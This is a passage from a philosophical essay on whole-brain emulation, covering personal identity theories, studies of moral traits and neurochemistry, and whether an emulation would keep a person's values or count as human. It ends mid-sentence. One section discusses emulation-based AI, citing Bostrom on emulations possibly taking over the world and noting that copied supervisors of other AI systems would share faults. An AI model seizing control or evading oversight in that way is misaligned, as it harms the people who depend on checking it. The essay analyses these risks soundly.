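The second emulation keeps 49% of the connections, so it is not strongly connected to Anna. But an unbroken chain makes it continuous with her, so by the psychological criterion it is still Anna. After *n* such transfers, 10,000 × 0.7ⁿ connections remain, which is about 280 after ten transfers and one after 26. By the same criterion, the last emulation in the series would still be Anna, as long as no two transfers happened on the same day.

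That condition is needed because Parfit counts connections over a day. If the builders make both transfers on Monday, only 4,900 connections hold over that day, and Anna does not survive. If they make the second transfer on Tuesday, she survives, even though the resulting emulation could be exactly the same.

The two transfers might also tend to lose the same things, such as memories that depend on very small synapses. The second would then remove less of what the first preserved, and up to 70% of the connections could survive both. Overlapping losses therefore do less damage than independent ones, unlike the shared errors described earlier, which do more.

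Nobody could count these connections. Anna's memory of her wedding might be one connection or several hundred, depending on how finely we divide it. We also don't know whether it should count for more than her belief that Paris is in France. If every connection counts equally, an emulation might keep 70% of them by keeping her general knowledge, yet lose every memory of her own life. Counting synapses instead would be a poor substitute. McKenzie and colleagues asked how long after death it would become impossible to trace 95% of a brain's synapses, but they call that percentage arbitrary. Tracing 95% of the synapses also need not preserve 95% of the memories.

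One half is an arbitrary figure too. Gustafsson's *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* repeats Anthony Brueckner's objection that it is hard to see why this number should have special significance. Parfit says that we can't plausibly define precisely what counts as enough. His threshold also depends on how many connections nearly everyone has, whereas the standard of ordinary change compares Anna with herself. So if Anna had 20,000 connections, she could lose three quarters of them and still pass Parfit's test.

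### Parfit's combined spectrum

Parfit argues that no other threshold is correct either, using an imaginary series of operations on himself. In the first, surgeons do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of his cells, so he wakes up with a few of Greta Garbo's apparent memories and a new enjoyment of acting. Each later operation goes a little further. In the last, the surgeons destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo at age 30 from new matter.

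The person who wakes up in the first case is Parfit, and the person in the last case certainly isn't. He may cease to exist between two neighbouring cases. A few cells and a single memory would then determine whether he survived, and no experiment could reveal which ones. Asking the patients wouldn't help, because people can be wrong about who they are.

The other possibility, which Parfit accepts, is that in the middle of the series there is no answer to whether the person is still Parfit. He calls this an empty question, because once we know which cells and memories remain, we know everything. He compares it to asking about a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name, the same rules and some of the same members. If its rules don't cover this, there may be no fact about whether it is the same club.

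Builders could produce a similar series of emulations, starting with Anna and ending with her sister Bea, by replacing more and more of Anna's settings with Bea's. It is hard to believe that one ion channel setting marks the boundary between them.

The argument assumes that a person's psychology depends on her brain and can change gradually with it. If Anna had a soul that either stayed or left, surgeons might find that she remained entirely herself up to a certain point and then suddenly disappeared. Parfit thinks there could have been evidence for such a soul, but the effects of brain injuries don't follow that pattern.

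Some philosophers believe that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't discover, so that removing one particular grain turns a heap into something else. If they are right, being Anna would have a sharp boundary too. But its position would depend on how people happen to use words, and it would be strange for her to dread an operation because it fell just on the wrong side of that boundary.

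Parfit's main conclusion is that identity is not what matters in survival. Identity is all or nothing, at least in its logic (Parfit 1973), while most of the relations we care about come in degrees. Parfit (1971) imagines two people who fuse into one. One hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The resulting person is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter. Parfit thinks this is neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and says that "only the very self-satisfied" would regard losing some of their traits and desires as dying. An emulation that uses average values for whatever the scan couldn't read is rather like the original person fused with the average person.

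If Parfit is right, Anna has no special reason to care whether an emulation preserves 50% of her connections. One with 49% would be slightly worse for her than one with 51%, and much worse than one with 90%. A court might need a line to decide whether the emulation owns her house, and it could choose 50%. Parfit allows such decisions, but says it would be irrational to treat one side of the line as ordinary survival and the other as death.

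It is harder to think of identity as a matter of degree when considering pain. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a surgeon who plans to hurt you, but promises to erase your memories and give you Napoleon's character first. Few people would find the promise reassuring. The pain will apparently be either yours or someone else's, and it is hard to understand how it could be 49% yours.

Williams's example suggests that you survive as long as your brain does, however much your psychology changes. Parfit responds with a series of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of your brain with exact duplicates of its parts. The same reasoning by small steps suggests that you don't need your particular brain either. Parfit admits that his view is hard to believe, but he thinks a sharp boundary between surviving and not surviving is even less plausible.

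### Other standards

Animalists such as the philosopher Eric Olson hold that a person is a human animal and exists for as long as that animal is alive. On this view, if Anna fell into a permanent vegetative state, she would still exist, even with no psychological connections to her earlier self. An emulation isn't an animal, so no degree of fidelity would make it her.

One argument for animalism is that the animal in Anna's chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Anna isn't that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair. But if surgeons moved the thinking part of her brain into another body, most people would expect Anna to go with it, whereas on Olson's view she would stay behind without it. Olson replies that we may care about whoever inherits our psychology without being that person. Animalism is therefore less of an obstacle to emulation than it seems, because Anna could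 accept that the scan will kill her and still want a good emulation to take over her life.

Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), holds that Anna next year is whatever has grown most closely out of Anna now, provided that it is close enough. Success criterion 5 sets no such minimum, so a poor emulation can meet it by resembling the original person more than it resembles anyone else.

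Under Nozick's closest-continuer theory, an emulation of Anna is Anna only if it is close enough to her and closer than any rival. An emulation with 70% of her neural connections might be Anna if it is the only one, but not if another company makes one with 90%. If two emulations are equally close, neither is Anna. This seems odd, because making a second emulation doesn't make the first any less like her. Nozick gives no figure for "close enough", and he allows the importance of memory, character and body to depend partly on what the person cares about.

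On narrative views, a connection's importance depends on its place in a life. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argues that an action or experience belongs to a person if it fits into the story by which they understand themselves. They don't have to tell this story aloud, but they must be able to explain themselves when asked, and the story must largely match the facts.

An emulation could forget nearly every ordinary day and still meet this narrative standard. It would do much worse if it forgot the ten years in which Anna married and had two children, because much of what she now does would no longer make sense to it. Invented memories of those years might make its story coherent, but the story would be false. The philosopher Galen Strawson objects to such theories because he doesn't experience his life as a story, which suggests that being a person doesn't require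 it.

### Amnesia and dementia

In 1985 a viral infection destroyed much of the memory of the British musician Clive Wearing. He forgot new experiences within about half a minute and could recall very little of his past. But he could still play the piano and conduct, and he greeted his wife with joy whenever she came into the room.

On Locke's theory, Clive Wearing, who has severe amnesia, isn't the man his wife married. Parfit disagrees, because he thinks psychological connections other than memory are important enough for someone to survive complete amnesia. Most people with amnesia lose their memories of particular experiences and some facts about their own past, but they still know other facts and can speak or swim.

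A much milder loss is a problem for theories that rely on memory. Parfit describes a sleeping pill that makes people forget the half-hour before they fall asleep. Gustafsson asks us to imagine being in that half-hour. If only memories count, nothing connects you now with the person who will wake up tomorrow. Learning that the pill was a fatal poison should therefore be no worse than learning that it was a sleeping pill, which is absurd.

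We could try to fix this by letting the chain run back to before you took the pill and then forward to the morning. But if Anna split into two people, the same rule would make each continuous with the other. Each would have reason to care about the other's future as her own, which also seems wrong. Gustafsson concludes that a purely psychological relation can't be what matters, and that the connections have to run through a continuing brain. If so, emulations can't provide what matters, however accurate they are.

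Gustafsson also considers the simpler response of counting beliefs, desires and character as well as memories, since these normally last through the night. This response also works for an emulation that has lost Anna's memories of the last few minutes before the scan.

Dementia destroys far more, but usually slowly. Suppose Anna loses 0.1% of her remaining connections every day. After five years she has about 16% left (0.999¹⁸²⁶ ≈ 0.16), but each day she was strongly connected to who she was the day before. By the psychological criterion she is still Anna, while an emulation that woke up with the same 16% would not be. The table gives each theory's most natural answers to the question "Is it Anna?"

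| Theory | Patient with profound amnesia | Patient in late dementia | Emulation with her character and knowledge, but no memories of her life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke's memory theory | No | No, once the memories have gone | No |
| Psychological continuity with any reliable cause | Yes, if enough other connections remain | Yes, if the decline was gradual | Yes, if enough other connections remain |
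| Parfit on what matters | Much of it survives | Less and less survives | Much of it survives |
| Animalism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Closest continuer | Yes, if close enough | Yes, if close enough | Yes, if close enough and it has no equal or better rival |
| Narrative view | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Most families treat a mother with dementia as the same person, which is a reason to doubt Locke's theory and perhaps the narrative view. But she still has a familiar body, so we can't tell how much they are responding to it and how much to what remains of her mind. An emulation of her would not have that body to help her family see her as the same person.

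### What makes people say someone has changed

Psychologists have studied which losses make others think that someone is no longer the same person. Moral traits mattered most in all five experiments in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), which were conducted online with American volunteers. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) explain that one might expect memory to matter most, because people may see their memories as forming one continuous consciousness and because no two people have the same memories.

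In the first experiment, 148 people read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Different groups read that he had lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories of his life, his desires, his moral conscience, or nothing. They rated the claim that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if he had lost nothing, 2.7 if he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 for either amnesia or loss of desire, and 4.8 for loss of conscience. The effect of amnesia is large, roughly 0.9 standard deviations judging by the reported statistics. Even so, the average was above the neutral point of 4 only for loss of conscience.

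In the second experiment, 209 people rated, from 0% to 100%, how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. The average rating was 60.7% for moral traits, 51.8% for other personality traits and 39.2% for memories. The gap between moral traits and memories was also large, at about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the difference between each person's two scores.

But the average for memories depends heavily on which memories the researchers listed. Knowing how to ride a bike scored 20% and memories of commuting 22%, while cherished memories of time with parents scored 53% and traumatic memories 66%. The last two average 59%, almost as much as the moral traits. So the experiment is better evidence that trivial memories hardly matter than that memory in general matters less than morality.

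In the other experiments, the gap between moral traits and other mental features varied in size. When 318 people imagined a soul moving to a new body, they rated moral traits only slightly more likely than memories to go with it (4.7 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Another 118 people chose which traits would survive reincarnation, and they picked each of ten moral traits more often than any of ten others, including intelligence. When 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years, they thought moral changes would alter his true self by 62% on average, compared with 36% for the listed changes in memory.

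Strohminger and Nichols's 2015 study, *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, is more persuasive because it concerns real patients. They surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS. The relatives perceived the most change of identity in frontotemporal dementia, which often alters what patients care about, and the least in ALS, which mainly affects movement. Moral change was the main predictor of how much a patient seemed to have become someone else, and memory loss had no measurable effect. However, a patient who has become cruel or indifferent is also much harder to care for, which may have influenced the relatives' answers.

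None of this shows that Jim would literally cease to exist if he lost his conscience. People who say that a patient isn't the same person may only mean that he has changed a great deal, and a scale from 0% to 100% encourages them to answer that way. In the last experiment, becoming a racist scored 74%, but presumably few of the volunteers would have denied that the friend was still the person entitled to his pension.

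The answers also depend on who is judging. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less extra weight, or none. The more likely explanation is that people base their answers on what they care about, though these people may be missing something that everyone else can see. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* suggests that beliefs about a true self may come from a general tendency to believe that things have hidden essences. If so, the answers reflect a habit of thought that isn't specific to persons.

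These judgements would be poor evidence if identity were a hidden fact, like the presence of a soul. But if Parfit is right that there is no such fact in borderline cases, nobody can be wrong about it, and we only have to decide how much we should care about each loss. The studies are useful evidence of what people do care about, though mostly in other people. Anna might care more than her family does about keeping memories nobody else shares.

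### Why memory may matter less

Although many people who hope to survive as emulations want above all to keep their memories, only Locke's theory makes memories of experiences indispensable, and it can't account for ordinary forgetting. Anna has already forgotten almost all of her days. She probably couldn't name one thing she did on a given Tuesday ten years ago, and she doesn't think part of her died when she forgot it. An emulation that lost a tenth of her remaining memories at random would still be Anna, but she would remember less.

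Some memories matter because of what depends on them. In the pill experiment, losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, while losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19%. An emulation of Anna that forgot her husband would lose a relationship, many of her plans, and the reasons for much of what she does.

In McKenzie and colleagues' survey, 17 of 21 practitioners said that being able to trace the connections between neurons would convince them that preservation had probably kept the information critical for identity and most long-term memories. They may be right about the memories, but a map of those connections reveals much less about temperament. An emulation built from the map alone might remember a person's life well but seem like a stranger to their family.

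## Whether a person's values would carry over

If an emulation of Anna seems like a stranger to her family, it may have lost only her patience and sense of humour, or it may no longer care about the things she cared about. The emulation has value continuity with Anna if it cares about, chooses and endorses on reflection the same things she would if she were in its place. These may differ from what she wanted on the day of the scan, because her own values would have kept changing. If being robbed would have made her less trusting, being robbed should make the emulation less trusting too.

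### Saying, choosing and endorsing

People's stated values, their choices and what they would endorse on reflection usually agree, but not always. Anna may say she cares about the climate and still fly to Lisbon four times a year. A smoker may light a cigarette every morning but wish, when he thinks about it, that he didn't want one. Drugs can also separate judgement from choice. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* reports that damping people's negative emotions changed what they chose but not what they judged to be wrong.

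Stated values are the easiest of the three to copy. A language model trained on Anna's diary could list her principles, and so could an emulation that remembered them but no longer acted on them. The emulation's choices are better evidence of whether her values carried over, provided something is at stake.

Endorsement on reflection is the hardest to check because the emulation has to judge by whatever temperament it received, as it does when it reports that it feels like Anna. If a fault makes it less troubled by other people's pain, it may sincerely approve of the change.

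An emulation could have all of Anna's memories and still make different choices from her. Suppose her brother asks to borrow £5,000. She remembers that he never repaid the last loan, and that he looked after her for a month when she was ill. Her decision depends on both memories and on how much weight she gives each. An emulation that remembered both events perfectly, but felt slightly more resentment and slightly less gratitude, might refuse where Anna would have agreed.

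The brain probably stores some of that weighting in its synapses, which a good scan would capture. But the effect of those synapses at any moment also depends on the brain's chemistry, and there are several medical examples of what happens when that chemistry changes.

### Gambling and dopamine

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease partly with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on the brain's dopamine receptors. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. The largest study of this effect, called DOMINION, covered 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers selected patients at random during visits to clinics in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them about these four problems. MDedge reported the results from a conference:

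| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% | 2.72 |

An odds ratio of 2.72 means the odds of having a disorder were 2.72 times as high among patients on the drugs. The researchers did not assess patients with dementia, so failing memory is an unlikely explanation, though a direct test of memory would be better evidence.

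DOMINION compared patients at a single time, and people who receive agonists may differ from those who don't. Later studies give stronger evidence that the drugs are responsible. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found impulse control disorders in 15.4% of 253 Luxembourg patients who took agonists and 6.9% of 217 who did not. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the disorders became more common in those taking agonists. They also report in a conference abstract, *Frequency of impulse control disorder in Parkinson's*, that patients who didn't take agonists had about the same rate as healthy people.

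In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* compared 613 patients with 179 people without the disease. Impulse control disorders affected 12.7% of the patients and 1.6% of the comparison group, and the risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonist. Patients with these disorders were also more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill, so the drugs may partly amplify tendencies people already have.

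The size of the effect varies a lot. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found such disorders in only 9 of 217 patients in Shanghai, or about 4%. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one such behaviour, but the survey relied on self-reports and counted excessive hobbies. Most of the behaviours were less common in people who had stopped taking agonists than in people still taking them, which suggests that the change is at least partly reversible.

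These patients' values may not have changed. If a man gambles away his savings and is ashamed of it, his choices have changed but he still endorses the same things. If he also comes to think that saving is cowardly, what he endorses has changed too. In an emulation of him, a change in choices alone would be easier to discover, because the emulation would complain about its own behavior.

### Moral judgement after brain damage

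The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps produce social emotions such as guilt and compassion. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six people who had damage to this region on both sides of the brain with twelve people who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. Everyone judged 50 imaginary situations, including "personal" dilemmas that involved harming somebody directly, such as pushing one person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five.

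The six patients were more likely to approve of the harm in personal dilemmas, with odds ratios of 2.81 compared with the healthy group and 3.30 compared with the other patients. In the 13 personal dilemmas on which the comparison groups were not unanimous, the ratios were 4.70 and 5.38. The groups did not differ significantly on the less personal dilemmas or on questions unrelated to morality. Because there were only six patients, the true effects could be much larger or smaller than these figures.

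The patients' intelligence was generally normal, and people with this kind of brain damage still know the moral rules of their society. Four of the six scored in the normal range on a general memory test, and two scored below it. But a clinician, drawing on interviews and reports from their families, rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. An emulation of Anna with a fault in the same place could correctly answer questions about ethics and her life story, and still approve of things that would have appalled her.

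*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* lists two more studies, from other laboratories, in which such patients were more willing to endorse harming someone to benefit a greater number. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that they also tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect what the person intended.

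But these dilemmas only test judgments about what somebody ought to do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that nobody knows what the patients would do in a real emergency, and that they behaved differently in a game with real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. These patients rejected unfair offers unusually often, although someone reasoning without emotion would take the money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger, which a personal slight provokes but a story about strangers does not. The injury made the patients colder in one setting and quicker to anger in another, so builders couldn't correct a similar fault in an emulation by turning its emotions up or down.

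Damage to the memory system can also alter moral judgement. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than healthy people did, whereas the prefrontal patients approved of it more often. So although values can change while memory survives, builders can't assume that a fault in the memory system will leave values unchanged.

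### Serotonin and the price of pain

The evidence from serotonin is more relevant to small errors because it comes from healthy people. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers (24, according to NEJM Clinician) citalopram, an antidepressant that makes serotonin act for longer. Each person also took a placebo and a drug that acts on noradrenaline, without knowing which was which. On citalopram, they were less likely to approve of directly harming one person to save many, but their views on less personal harms did not change. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, add that nearly all of the effect came from the more empathetic volunteers.

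The experiment was small, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the part with dilemmas. *Normal Human Variation* also warns against reading too much into answers about imaginary cases that people disagree about anyway. A later experiment used real pain and real money.

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, asked people to make 172 choices between earning more money and causing fewer electric shocks. Sometimes the shocks were for themselves and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out. Leaving aside an adjustment for loss aversion, the researchers modelled the appeal of an option as

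ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where *Δm* is the extra money, *Δs* is the number of extra shocks, and *κ* is how much the person minds the pain. Someone with a *κ* of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit. Setting *ΔV* to zero gives the price at which a person is indifferent, which is *κ/(1 − κ)* per shock.

In the first study, 89 people took citalopram or a placebo. The drug raised the price of a shock to oneself from 35p to 60p, and of a shock to a stranger from 44p to 73p. Judging by the reported statistics, *κ* rose by about 0.6 standard deviations for oneself and 0.5 for others. People on the drug delivered 35 fewer shocks to the stranger over the whole experiment. The drug did not affect pain thresholds, and changes in mood did not explain the result.

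In the second study, 86 people took either levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, or a placebo. Those on the placebo wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Levodopa reduced this difference, and people on it gave the stranger about ten more shocks. This effect was weaker, and when the researchers analysed both studies together, they could not show that the two drugs differed in their effect on the difference.

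*Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* also supports the broader claim that serotonin affects how people treat one another. People on citalopram cooperated more in a game that rewards betrayal, as the researchers had predicted.

Millions of people take citalopram, and we don't think the drug turns them into different people. On most theories, then, an error of this size would not threaten Anna's identity. But it could change by two thirds the amount she would pay to spare a stranger pain. Patients also know they are taking a drug and can usually stop, whereas the emulation might never discover the error.

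### Where accuracy matters most

An emulation would have to model the systems that release dopamine and serotonin far more accurately than their size suggests. They contain only a tiny share of the brain's neurons, so a model could omit them all and still meet the completeness thresholds described earlier. Builders would have to reproduce how much of each chemical the cells release and how each kind of cell responds, which a wiring map mostly doesn't show.

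Anna's behaviour can help builders tune these settings, but they have to choose the right behaviour. Drugs that act on dopamine can restore a patient's movement and also turn the patient into a gambler. Builders who adjusted an emulation's dopamine until it walked and spoke like Anna might stop at a setting that made it want different things than Anna did.

An emulation also needs to carefully reproduce the prefrontal regions that weigh outcomes and the rules by which the brain learns. If a learning rule were slightly wrong, the emulation might wake up with Anna's values but respond to disappointment, praise or grief in ways that gradually led it to values she would never have adopted. Losing some random memories or some sharpness of vision would probably have little effect on her values.

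The functional tests that Linssen and Koene propose should therefore include choices with real consequences. Before the scan, testers could measure how much Anna would pay to spare herself or a stranger a shock, how much risk she accepts, and how long she will wait for a larger reward. Afterwards, they could give the emulation the same choices.

A small error in one of these quantities can be hard to see. Suppose Anna discounts the future at 3% a year, so she gives an outcome *t* years away a weight of 1/1.03ᵗ. Her emulation has all her memories but discounts at 4%.

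| Years away | Anna's weight (3%) | Emulation's weight (4%) | Emulation's weight as a share of Anna's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 99% |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 38% |

Each of them can spend £1,000 today to prevent £3,000 of damage in thirty years. Anna values preventing the damage at about £1,240 today, so she pays, while the emulation values it at about £925 and doesn't. Both may say, truthfully, that they care about their grandchildren. A test limited to choices about next year would rarely distinguish them, yet they would disagree about pensions, forests and nuclear waste.

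### How much error is tolerable

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that losing a single component of human values could make the future worthless. His main example is boredom. If a mind with nearly all our values but no aversion to repetition controlled the future, it might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. He claims that several different losses would be this bad, but not that every loss would be.

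Whether an error is harmless or ruinous depends partly on how a mind trades one good against another. Suppose that Anna divides her resources among several goods to maximise

U = Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ

where *xᵢ* is what she spends on each good and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. Her best plan gives each good a share equal to its weight. If friendship has a weight of 0.10 for Anna and 0.08 for her emulation, the emulation devotes 8% of its resources to friends instead of 10%. By Anna's own standard, that is only about as bad as losing 0.25% of everything she has. But if friendship has no weight at all for the emulation, it spends nothing on friends. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so by Anna's standard nothing else could make up for this.

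If instead she maximises Σ wᵢxᵢ, the best plan puts everything into the good with the largest weight. Changing two weights from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 then changes the entire plan. Most people behave more like the first formula, partly because they get bored. An emulation that has all of Anna's concerns in slightly wrong proportions may therefore be fairly safe. One that lacks a concern, or lacks whatever makes her seek variety, may not be.

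The prefrontal patients are some evidence against the bleakest reading of Yudkowsky's argument. They had lost much of their capacity for empathy and guilt, yet they all rejected harms with no good excuse, such as abandoning a baby because it was a burden. They had learnt the rules before their injuries and still knew them. This evidence is limited, though, because they lived among people who enforced those rules, and none of them had control over the future.

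Those who expect errors to be tolerable can point out that human values already differ enormously. *Serotonin Transporter Genotype (5-HTTLPR) Predicts Utilitarian Moral Judgments* notes that even medical researchers disagree about whether it is right to give some patients in a trial a placebo. If the emulation's values fall within the normal human range, it is no more dangerous than a neighbour with the same values. This won't satisfy Anna, who wants her own aims pursued and not her neighbour's. It is a better answer for someone who worries about society as a whole, because societies can correct individuals through argument, dismissal from jobs, legal punishment and elections.

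These corrections work because most people don't share the individual's fault. If one method of emulation made everybody slightly less averse to hurting strangers, the jurors, judge and legislators would have changed in the same way as the defendant, so they would see less to punish. As with the synapses discussed earlier, random errors would leave the median voter's position roughly unchanged, but a shared error would shift it by the full amount. Each emulation might still be within the normal human range, so tests of individuals could miss the problem.

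Social correction could even make things worse. An accurate emulation would be unusual in such a society, and its friends might think it squeamish and encourage it to get help.

Societies sometimes discover faults that affect nearly everyone. Lead from petrol harmed children across whole countries, and researchers could show this partly because some children had absorbed more lead than others. If every emulation had the same fault, researchers could not compare badly affected emulations with less affected ones. They could instead use biological people for comparison, while enough remained, or emulations made by an independent method. Old laws and books would also help, though emulations could amend the laws and might dismiss the books as sentimental.

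### Emulations as a source of AI with human values

Some people hope to use emulation to build advanced AI systems that share our values, because an emulation would start with human motives and nobody would have to write them down. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says that capturing a person's evaluative dispositions would presumably take a very high-fidelity emulation. He doubts that even a perfect copy would be safe, since people can be selfish and cruel, and it is hard to predict how anyone would behave with vastly greater intelligence and a chance to take over the world.

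Bostrom also suggests that builders might adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, but leaves open whether they could do so precisely enough. The serotonin experiments offer some hope, since a single drug made people less willing to hurt others. But in the 2010 study it barely affected people with little empathy, who are presumably the ones one would most want to change.

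Zanichelli and colleagues report, as one motive for the field, the hope that AI systems with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values, but they don't argue for it. Such an architecture would not be enough by itself, because kind and cruel people have much the same one. At best it would give a system values somewhere in the human range. A model that met only Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for an emulation might not have even those, since it could leave out neuromodulation.

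Schons writes that he began studying emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. He thought AI models might share more of our values if people could transfer thought and behaviour into them directly from brains. He is now less certain, but he attributes this to the speed of AI development rather than to doubt about whether an emulation would keep a person's values. His change of mind is therefore not evidence about how much fidelity is enough.

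Sceptics of whole-brain emulation raise different objections about fidelity depending on how the emulations would be used. One plan is to make many copies of a few trustworthy people and have them supervise other AI systems. The copies would have to keep the originals' values for as long as the work lasted, which might be years, so their learning rules would have to be right as well as their initial state. They would also share any fault, which makes them poor checks on one another.

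A second plan is to start with an accurate emulation and make it more and more intelligent. An accurate scan would guarantee only the values the emulation starts with. If one antidepressant tablet can change how much a person would pay to spare a stranger pain, a much larger alteration to the brain could change a great deal more.

The least demanding plan is to study an emulation as a specimen of human values. A modest error would then do less damage, because the emulation would have no power and researchers could compare its choices with those of living people. They would need several emulations, since one person's values don't represent everyone's. For many questions, though, interviews and experiments with living people would work just as well and wouldn't require anyone to die. An emulation would be most useful for finding out what someone would come to value after centuries of reflection,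 which we can't learn from interviews. But small errors in how the emulation learns would also have the most time to grow over those centuries.

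## What would make an emulation human

An emulation that had lost Anna's values could still be human, since most humans don't share her values either. Whether it is human depends on what we mean by the word. In the biological sense, a human is a member of *Homo sapiens*. In the psychological sense, a human is anything that feels, learns and reasons in roughly the way people typically do. In the evaluative sense, a human is anyone who carries on what made humanity worth preserving. Today almost everyone who is human in one sense is human in the others, so we rarely have to choose between them. We would have to choose with emulations, and a more accurate scan would help an emulation qualify as human in only some of these senses.

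### Species as lineages

Chemists define gold by its structure, so any atom with 79 protons is gold, whether it formed in a star or a laboratory. If biologists defined species the same way, by a list of features, a good enough copy of a human would be a human. But the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued in the 1970s that species are not kinds. Hull thought they were historical individuals, as Evolving Thoughts, a blog on the philosophy of biology, explains. On this view, a species is one large object that begins at a particular place and time, spreads, changes and eventually ends. Organisms belong to it by descent, much as people belonged to the Habsburg family by birth rather than by having the family's distinctive jaw.

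Hull concluded from this that if animals exactly like some extinct pterodactyl evolved again from different ancestors, they would be a new species. Exact resemblance is therefore not enough for membership in a species. An emulation of Anna is not an organism and has no parents, so it isn't a member of *Homo sapiens*, and modelling her brain at level 10 instead of level 4 wouldn't change that.

Descent from a human doesn't make something a human. In 1951 doctors took cells from a tumour in a woman called Henrietta Lacks, and their descendants still grow in laboratories around the world. These cells are alive and their DNA came from her, yet nobody thinks a dish of them is a person. So Anna's emulation wouldn't be human just because it was copied from her, even if copying is a kind of descent. One could argue that it is, since DNA passes from parent to child by copying, and the emulation, unlike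 the new pterodactyls, has its features because Anna had them. But the emulation has an even weaker biological claim than Lacks's cells, because it has no cells or DNA.

The atom-for-atom physical copy that Sandberg and Bostrom mention is a harder case. If a machine assembled such a copy of Anna from raw chemicals, the copy would eat, age and catch colds, and it could have children with ordinary people. Under a strict lineage view, it still wouldn't be human, because it has no parents. Many people would loosen the view for this reason. But if they counted the physical copy as human because it lives and breeds as humans do, they would still exclude software.

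### Typical human psychology

Hull also concluded that there is no such thing as human nature. Traits that all humans share, such as needing oxygen, belong to other animals too, while those that only humans have, such as complex language, are missing in some humans, including newborn babies. Even if some trait were both universal and distinctive today, evolution could remove it later without ending the species. If Hull is right, we can't check an emulation against a list of traits that every human has and nothing else does, because we can't write such a list.

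Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, replies that many of the charges against the idea of human nature are unwarranted. He defines human nature as the properties humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. An evolved trait only has to be common among humans to count, even if some people lack it or chimpanzees also have it. Walking on two legs is part of human nature even though some people can't walk. The belief that water is wet isn't, although nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it from experience.

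Machery avoids Hull's objection because his account describes a species and doesn't try to say which individuals are human. To apply it to an emulation, we have to add a rule of our own, such as that a mind is human in the psychological sense if it has most of the mental traits on Machery's list. This rule is close to success criterion 4, which requires the full range of typical human behaviour and learning. "Most" is vague, but requiring the full range would be too strict, since a man born blind doesn't have the full range of human perception.

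In *Human Nature*, Ramsey rejects sorting traits into those that belong to our nature and those that don't. He prefers a trait cluster account, in which human nature is the way traits go together across the lives people could lead. On this account, an emulation wouldn't count as human just because it resembled one at a single moment. A model with frozen synapses might seem like a shy teenager for an afternoon, but it could never grow out of its shyness or become bitter after a divorce.

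To be human in the psychological sense, an emulation must therefore accurately reproduce what human brains have in common, especially the chemistry of motivation and the rules of learning, but it doesn't have to match any particular brain.

### An emulation of nobody

Suppose builders combine scans of a thousand people into an emulation of no particular person. If they average the cells' settings, the emulation may not work. In one case, a model neuron built by averaging behaved differently from every neuron that went into the average. The builders can't average the wiring at all, because most neurons in one human brain have no exact counterpart in another.

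Averaging whole personalities would be safer, but the result would still be peculiar. Around 1950 the US Air Force measured 4,063 pilots, and a researcher called Gilbert Daniels looked for those who were close to average on ten bodily dimensions at once. He found none. The same thing would happen with minds. If people differ on 100 independent traits, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical person's distance from the average is
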